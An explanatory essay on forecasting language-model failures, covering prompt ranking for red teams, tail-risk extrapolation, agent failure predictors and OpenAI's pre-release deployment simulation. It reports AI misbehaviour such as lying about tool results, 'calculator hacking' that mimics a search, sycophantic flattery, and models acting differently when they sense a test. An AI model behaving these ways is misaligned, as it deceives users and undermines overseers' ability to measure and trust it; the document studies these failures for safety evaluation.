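Models can also fail on requests that they usually handle safely, if the requests are repeated enough times. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 tries at each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come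 from the automated judge mislabeling harmless answers as harmful. The number of tries also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 tries each.

### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

Broadwater and Broadwater built and checked their ranking in five steps:

1. They ran each of the 5,694 AIRBench prompts five times on Qwen 2.5 7B and five times on Gemma 3n E4B, another small open model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a failure.
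2. They described each prompt with 1,059 numbers. An embedding supplied 1,024 of them, and the other 35 were simple facts about the text, such as its length, punctuation and reading level.
3. They divided the prompts into five parts, keeping prompts with the same intent together. They fitted a model to the results from four parts, used it to score the prompts in the fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had a score.
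4. They removed the prompts that had already failed and ranked the rest, which left 4,923 for Qwen and 5,610 for Gemma.
5. They checked the ranking against a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, which they had not used to fit the model.

The predictor was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it. For Qwen, testing the top 10% of the ranking gave the lift of 2.54 reported earlier. For Gemma, the top 10% contained 40 hidden failures in 561 prompts, or 7.1% against a base rate of 3.8%, for a lift of 1.87 and a recall of 18.7%. The 95% intervals for lift are 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, but they leave out the uncertainty from fitting XGBoost. Gemma's lift may be lower because there were fewer failures to learn from. Only 84 of its prompts failed in the first five runs, compared with 771 of Qwen's.

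The ranking is most useful after a broad first pass. Qwen's first pass exposed 771 failing prompts in 28,470 responses, or about 27 per 1,000. Running the 493 top-ranked prompts 150 times each exposed another 201 in 73,950 responses, or 2.7 per 1,000. This was about a tenth of the first pass's rate, but more than double the roughly 1.1 per 1,000 expected from picking 493 prompts at random.

A team could also use the 73,950 responses to run all 4,923 remaining prompts another 15 times. If every hidden failure occurred in 2% of responses, this would find 26% of them, slightly more than the 25.4% that the ranking found. If they occurred in only 0.5% of responses, it would find about 7%. Broadwater and Broadwater only compared ways of choosing which prompts to run 150 times, so their results don't show that this is better than running all the prompts 15 more times.

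### Simple rules and complex ones

Simpler rules did nearly as well as XGBoost. The table gives the lift from testing the top 10% of each ranking.

| Ranking rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortest prompts first | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| XGBoost with only the benchmark's labels, such as category | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
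| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Average similarity to the five closest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| XGBoost with embedding and text facts | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost with all 1,819 features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

The best rules perform similarly. On Gemma, the top 10% contained 40 hidden failures when ranked by XGBoost with the embedding and text facts, 39 when ranked by the 20 nearest prompts, and 36 when ranked by similarity to known failures. Broadwater and Broadwater ran no statistical tests between the rules and do not claim that any is best. A team that already has embeddings could use either similarity rule in a spreadsheet and would probably find nearly as many failures.

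Logistic regression did much worse than the similarity rules. It had about four prompts per feature, far fewer than the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommended, while the similarity rules have no fitted weights.

A rule for predicting failures can transfer badly from one model to another, whether it comes from a tester's intuition or a formula. Testing the longest prompts first worked about as well as similarity on Gemma, but was worse than random choice on Qwen. When XGBoost used only the 35 text facts, its lift was 2.48 on Qwen but 1.12 on Gemma.

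Similarity is also a poor guide to which of several nearly identical prompts will cause a failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 wordings. A similarity rule would give both wordings nearly the same score. A team can therefore use the rule to find a promising group of prompts but not to choose the wording, so it makes sense to try several wordings of each selected prompt.

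### How far to trust the ranking

The automated judge made many mistakes. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Of the 77 responses that the judge had marked as failing to refuse a harmful task, the researcher considered 17 acceptable.

Over 150 runs, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would make 14% of perfectly safe prompts look like hidden failures, close to Qwen's base rate of 16.0%. Gemma's base rate of 3.8% suggests that random false alarms were much rarer than one in 1,000 on Gemma's responses. Consistent mistakes about certain kinds of prompt are harder to rule out. The same judge labeled the data used to fit and check the ranking, so the ranking may partly predict where the judge is wrong.

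A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, adds little evidence because its results are compatible with no predictive skill. When an instruction told Qwen to be careful, the top 10% of the 313 prompts contained one of the two hidden failures, a lift of 4.98 that depends on a single prompt. Without the instruction, the top 10% contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, a lift of 1.41.

The main result rests on one benchmark and two small models. The study did not test whether the ranking works on new subjects, on real users' messages or after a change to the system. It also had no human testers. To beat the similarity rule on Qwen, a tester would have had to pick 493 of the 4,923 prompts and find more than 190 failures among them.

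### Forecasting the worst prompt

A team may also want to know how bad the worst failure will be once a model receives far more prompts than anyone could test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test set, even when none of the test prompts has produced a failure. They first estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the bad behaviour, then convert it into a score:

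ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ is often close to a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

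If the line is straight, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times as large. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for one prompt in 10,000, or a failure probability of 0.56%. Multiplying once more gives 3.89 for one in 100,000, or 2.1%. A team that had tested 1,000 prompts could then expect the worst of 100,000 to fail about once in 50 tries.

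Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for theirs, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34%. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

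An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, but a user could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

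The method forecasts how risky the worst prompt will be but doesn't identify it. The forecasts can still help a red team divide its budget. In one experiment, a red team could generate more attacks with a cheap model or fewer with a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

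### When the line bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways these forecasts go wrong. The scores of the riskiest prompts may follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that users will eventually send. For example, if one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100.

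These problems also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of messages, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

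The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did. That is a poor assumption about attackers, who change their methods when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work.

### Knowing which tasks are hard

Several groups have built programs that monitor an AI agent's work in progress and predict whether it will fail, so that someone can stop the run and save money. They often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach such scores using only information about which tasks are hard.

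In one of their examples, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor that ignores what the agent does gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly. The other 18 pairs are ties, because both runs come from the same task, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task.

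In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same agent, then

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

In the example w is 18%, but in large benchmarks it is below 0.1%, so the overall figure contains almost no information about skill within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of skill on 80,036 runs by agents based on three Llama 3 models:

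| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 20 turns, for runs that last that long | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate of the same agent on the same task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

These results support using simple predictors to choose where to test, but they cast doubt on programs meant to stop failing runs early. A red team needs to know which tasks an agent is likely to fail, and a past failure rate predicted this far better than a program that read part of each run.

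One agent's failure rates can also help predict another's. Across 500 programming tasks, the success rates of agents based on two different models had a correlation of 0.86. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used one agent's record to choose which tasks the other should attempt on a budget of 2 million tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). The agent solved about 167 tasks in the chosen order, compared with 53 when it took all the tasks in turn. A red team could reverse such a ranking to find tasks that the agent will probably fail. However, the method also used each task's average token use, so much of the gain may have come from choosing tasks that needed few tokens. In another data set, where the two agents and their tasks differed more, using the first agent's record did slightly worse than starting with no record.

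*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found the same pattern in seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini. Each model had attempted 500 real software problems once. The share of 16 other models that failed a problem predicted whether a model would fail it with an AUROC of 0.92, while programs that read the first 20 steps of the model's run reached about 0.62. Adding those programs' scores to a prediction based on the problem's difficulty and the model's general ability did not measurably improve it.

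In repeated runs of two older Llama models, the difficulty of the problem accounted for 53% of the variation in results and differences between runs for 42%. Only 4.6% was due to one model being unusually good or bad at a particular problem. If other models are similar, a table of the coding problems that models generally fail would help much more in choosing tests than experience with one model's peculiar weaknesses. This may not hold for safety failures, because developers train their models to refuse different things.

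A red teamer who correctly ranks prompts from different categories by how likely a model is to fail on them may know only which categories are hard, which a table of past failure rates by category would also show. To demonstrate knowledge beyond the table, the red teamer has to rank prompts correctly within a category.

### Finding failures or measuring how common they are

Statisticians have a related method called active testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) defines it as choosing a small part of a pool of test questions to label, to estimate the whole pool's error rate as accurately as possible without bias. However, the best sample for estimating a failure rate is usually not the best one for finding failures.

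Suppose a team can test 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000. The model fails on 2% of the 900 ordinary prompts and 50% of the 100 risky ones, so its true failure rate is 6.8%.

| Which 100 prompts the team tests | Failures found on average | Typical error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 6.8 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 72 ordinary and 28 risky | 15.4 | 1.6 percentage points |
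| All 100 risky ones | 50 | no estimate for the other 900 |

The second plan follows Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics. The number of tests for each group is proportional to the group's size times the spread of its results, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's failure rate. The team then has to weight the ordinary group's failure rate by 90% and the risky group's by 10%. Without the weights, it would report a failure rate of 15.4%, more than twice the true rate.

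Finding failures and estimating the failure rate conflict most as aims in a category where the model fails on every prompt. A team looking for failures would test only that category, but estimating the rate would take very few tests there because the results never vary.

Neyman allocation requires a good guess about each group's results before the test, which a predictor can supply. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make the guesses with a second language model, which can be smaller than the one under test. They prepare it by putting examples in its prompt, which takes little compute, and they don't need to update it as results arrive. They found that this measured performance more accurately with less data than current standard practice. A red team could use the same guesses to look for failures, but it would have to rank by the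 predicted chance of failure and ignore the spread of results.

### Predicting results on new tasks

The most accurate predictors so far used a record of the same task, and predictors without one do much worse. In the runs by Llama agents, a predictor given only a new task's description and the name of its software project had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.95 for the task's own failure rate. In a second data set, the figures were 0.62 and 0.97. Richer descriptions can help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a separate study by Ge and colleagues that used them to reach 0.84 on new programming tasks.

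Predictors can also do fairly well on new questions of a familiar kind. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small classifier could predict from just a question and its picture whether a model would answer wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. When two models got the same question wrong, GPT-5 classified their errors as having the same cause 71% to 76% of the time.

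A model's score on a wholly new benchmark is harder to predict. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description of the test that left out its name and results. Forecasters had to predict each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the description. For papers published in 2025, always guessing the average score gave a mean error of 23.0 points. A nearest-neighbour rule, which used the scores of tests with similar descriptions, had a mean error of 21.2 points, and GPT-5 had one of 14.8.

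GPT-5 was better at ranking tests by difficulty, which is what a team choosing between tests needs, than at predicting exact scores. Its largest errors often came from assuming that a model would score near chance, or from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning. It may have seen some of the results during training, but it did about as well on 79 results it predicted just after the papers appeared, with an average error of 15.0 points.

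Park and colleagues also ran a small trial, one of the few to compare predictions by AI researchers and a fixed rule on the same AI test results. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores. Their average error was 19.6 points, against 21.7 for always guessing the average score. That rule had an advantage, since nobody could have known the average beforehand. But the students beat it by about as much as the nearest-neighbour rule did in the full data, and GPT-5's predictions for the same tests were more accurate than theirs. With only 140 predictions, and no red teamers among the students, this is weak evidence that specialists' intuition about an unfamiliar test is little better than a crude rule.

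### Failures unlike earlier ones

The main weakness of all these predictors is that they learn from known failures. A similarity rule gives its lowest scores to prompts that resemble no known failure, and some of those prompts may well trigger a new kind of failure. Even within a single benchmark, the top 10% of Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking missed about 75% of Qwen's hidden failures and 81% of Gemma's. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not prove a prompt is safe.

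Refitting a rule only to the prompts it selected can make this worse, because every new example comes from the areas the rule already selects from.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can predict the rare ones, however good the formula. They propose training the model until its results on ordinary prompts do predict its worst failures. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare attacks that the forecasts had missed, so somebody still had to think of those attacks first, and the researchers tested the model only on new examples of the kinds it had trained on.

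## Pre-release predictions checked against real use

Researchers have mostly tested predictors of model failures on benchmarks or on prompts written for testing. A developer can also test a prediction against real use by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, then releasing it and counting the failures. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. One of the rival forecasts simply assumed that every kind of failure would stay as common as before.

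### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
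3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The real rates came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. They also applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

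Deployment Simulation runs the new model on a random sample of ordinary prompts, so it is closer to a test than to a statistical rule. The simple statistical predictor is one of the two methods the study compares it with.

### The two rivals

The first rival was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

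ln(rate in real use) = α × ln(failure rate on the chosen prompts) + β

That means fitting two numbers to three data points, when Dawes would have recommended using far more data points. The test also covered only nine of the 20 categories.

The other competing method was the no-change rule, which needs no new tests because it predicts that each category's failure rate will be the same as the previous model's.

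### Up or down

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which failures will become more common. Nine categories and three releases give 27 cases for comparing the simulation with the chosen prompts. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and the chosen prompts did so in 7.

Three of the chosen prompts' six misses were in a single category, extremism. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the test showed no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the chosen prompts 9 times, which is not much better than guessing. The simulation probably is better at spotting large changes, but the evidence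 is a handful of cases. (The no-change rule never predicts a direction, so it has no score here.)

### How common each failure will be

Forecasting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting about 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. These are the results for six of GPT-5.4's categories, per 100,000 replies:

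| Category | No-change rule | Simulation | Chosen prompts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the simulation's rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change rule. Both also correctly identified the five most common categories, so a red team that only wanted to know which kinds of failure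 would be most frequent could have used the old rates.

Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance, based on the same log loss as Carlini's guessing game. If a forecast gives a category the rate p and the observed rate is r, its average loss per reply is:

loss = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change rule in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this good for the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

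Common categories dominate that average. The simulation gained most over the rule on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would triple, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its automated judge for fabricated facts is less precise. Without that category, the simulation would have beaten the rule, so I would call the result a draw, which is still good for a rule that takes almost no effort to apply.

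In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change rule in 8. But this comparison includes only categories where the no-change rule was bound to be badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which those will be. A developer does know before release where the simulation's prediction differs from the old rate. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and each method was closer in 4 of them.

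Some of those disagreements came from a bias that is easy to remove. The method underestimated harassment for both GPT-5.2 and the new model. Its simulations gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for the new model, whose real rate was 63.4. The forecast therefore looked like a large fall when compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, although the two simulations differed very little. OpenAI compared simulations with each other in its forecasts for GPT-5.6.

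The simulation beat the chosen prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmed because they corrected an error in the chosen-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The published figures imply that the no-change rule also beat the chosen prompts on the same loss measure, by nearly as much. GPT-5.4 handled all the chosen prompts on non-violent wrongdoing safely, which lowered the estimate for that category to 0.7 when the real rate was 11.4. A model can evidently stop failing on old prompts while still failing elsewhere, so a red team is probably better off keeping failure rates from a random sample than keeping only its best finds.

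The researchers filed the simulation's forecasts before release, then revised them in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before looking at the outcomes. In the comparison with the no-change rule, the p-value was 0.64 for the original forecasts and 0.20 for the revised ones. It rose to 0.66 when the researchers corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, so no version clearly beat the rule.

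Old rates will not always predict new ones this well. This method assumes no change, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. In the typical category, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that.

### The calculator that looked like a search

The simulation's largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change rule forecast that the rate would stay at 11.0, about a third of the observed rate.

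To find the cause of the error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that differences in what users asked for could not explain any remaining gap between simulated and real rates. They concluded that most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main problem, since fixed, was that the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

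OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cited early simulation results as a sign that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking then tripled, and extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Both are still rare, but developers should be careful about relying for reassurance on a method whose predictions can be off by a factor of 21.

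The earlier history of calculator hacking is more favourable to simulation. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so it could not be forecast from a past rate. The researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

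### Who else can use it, and for what

Models rarely classify simulated conversations as tests, which gives these conversations a clear advantage over most tests that people write. GPT-5.2, asked to distinguish real conversations from evaluations, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was about 99% or more. A red teamer who relies on invented scenarios could therefore miss failures in a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

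Outside red teams have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is well above chance but too unreliable to support firm conclusions.

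Random replay mainly finds common failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

The sampled conversations also reflect what people asked an older model to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

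GPT-5.4 remains the only release with a published check of forecasts that the researchers had fixed before seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included new forecasts and called the method experimental. By the next release, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. The improvements may well have been worth losing a second test of the method.

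### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is often cited in favour of human intuition. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

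OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to it in informal "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

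The testers did not predict sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but its account says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. They noticed that something had changed, which is useful and fits Klein's view that real experts can recognise an unfamiliar situation, but they did not identify what had changed or where it would do harm.

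The measurements failed because OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. The user trial counted measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which people may well give to a model that flatters them. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on the same ratings helped cause the problem. A larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to the company. It points out that the testers' unease was one signal among perhaps hundreds, that odd models are common during development, and that relying on such judgments "feels risky".

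How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that rate. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 17%. That would justify a closer look, though most of the alarms would still be false. People also remember this episode because the testers were right, and unease about an update that caused no trouble would not have made the news.

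### Old failures and new ones

Neither case measures how well red teamers predict failures. The chosen prompts' result of 7 out of 13 is not a score for human judgment, because those prompts were past failures rather than testers' guesses about GPT-5.4. Nobody asked OpenAI's red teamers to forecast the 20 rates. Forecasting them at the next release would take the red teamers perhaps an hour, and the company already has the fixed categories, other forecasts to compare against and a way to count the outcomes.

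The two cases suggest that when a failure is common and the new model resembles the old one, a tester's intuition is unlikely to improve on past rates. But past rates exist only for behaviour that someone has already counted. A rule that predicts no change from the old model would have had no past rate to use for sycophancy in April 2025 or for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1.

Replaying conversations and comparing the old and new models' replies might have caught the sycophancy, which was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. But a grader looking only for listed harms would probably have passed the flattery, so the open-ended audit, or a person reading the replies, would have had to recognise it as a problem.

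## Combining human judgment with a formula and dividing the test budget

People and formulas tend to miss different failures, so a red team has reason to use both. It can have a person describe each candidate test and a formula rank the tests from those descriptions, or it can let people and the formula each choose some of the tests.

### Letting a judge describe and a formula combine

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether a formula could improve on judgments about which training data will make a model misbehave. All the judges were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human red teamers.

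Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set will make one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. To get the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on various data sets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the data sets for the final test. The failure became more common in 22% of that test's 426 cases.

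Seventeen leading AI models, asked directly for a probability, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers then broke the problem into four signals:

- α is how often this kind of failure had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- γ is how consistently the data push a model towards this failure, as rated by an AI model that reads a report on the data.
- B is the highest γ for any kind of failure, a sign of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour.
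- b is how often the model chose the bad answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression combined them, with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average:

P(failure emerges) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b))

A case that is average on every signal gets a 12% chance. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to 48%, and if α is too, to 71%. (The negative weight on γ does not mean that such data are safer. γ and B are nearly the same number, and the formula does as well without γ.)

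| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate of this kind of failure (α) only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| α and b, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression. The gap of 0.016 in AUROC is smaller than the regression's standard error of about 0.027. But GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were much worse than the regression's, and it would have scored better by giving every case the base rate of 22%, which scores 0.173. A team that only wants a ranking could let a capable model combine the signals, but one that needs probabilities should use the regression.

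The past rate alone ranked cases better than any of the 17 models asked directly. But it is the same for every data set, so it can't show which data set will cause a given kind of failure, and its AUROC on that narrower task was 0.500. Adding b raised the AUROC to 0.700, and adding a rating from reading the data raised it to 0.800. The judges therefore supplied information that past rates lack, even though they were poor at turning it into a forecast.

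The regression's simplicity also helped it carry over to new models. More flexible methods did slightly better than the regression when Chen and colleagues checked them on weaker models, but on the five stronger models the flexible methods had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the regression. The benchmark covers only one way of training, on sets of 1,000 examples, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in conversation.

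### Using people's reasons instead of their guesses

In *Flock*, Cheng and Bernstein (2015) tried a similar division of labour with people. They showed paid online workers two examples, such as an honest hotel review and a fake one, and asked them to guess which was which and give a reason. Other workers turned the reasons into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the review mentions prices, and answered ten of these questions for every example. A machine-learning method then learned how much weight to give each answer.

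| Task | People guess directly | Formula with people's features | Formula with people's and machine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley painting | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | not tested |

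Most of the six tasks had only 200 examples, so a five-point gap on any one of them could be luck. But the formula did at least as well as direct guesses on all six. Adding people's features to the machine's also improved accuracy, which was 87% on hotel reviews with the machine's features alone.

Cheng and Bernstein asked ten people per task to rank the workers' features by importance, and the rankings had almost no correlation with the features' actual predictive value (between −0.18 and 0.16). For example, repetition was the best predictor of whether a joke was popular, but people ranked it last on average. This fits Dawes's view that people are better at finding cues than at weighing them.

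Red teams could copy this method cheaply. Testers would see one prompt that had made the model fail and one that had not, guess which was which, and explain why. Their reasons would become questions that someone could answer for every candidate prompt. Cheng and Bernstein paid about $35 per task to collect the features and $12 to label each one, though experienced testers would cost far more than online workers.

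### Giving people a rule to break

People can also search for exceptions to a rule that a program has found. In Vandenhof and Law's *Contradict the Machine* (2019), an algorithm approximates a classifier's confident predictions with short rules, such as one that any film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker sees a review that meets the rule's condition. If the review is negative, the classifier has made a confident mistake. If not, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still meets the condition, for example by adding "the best part was leaving."

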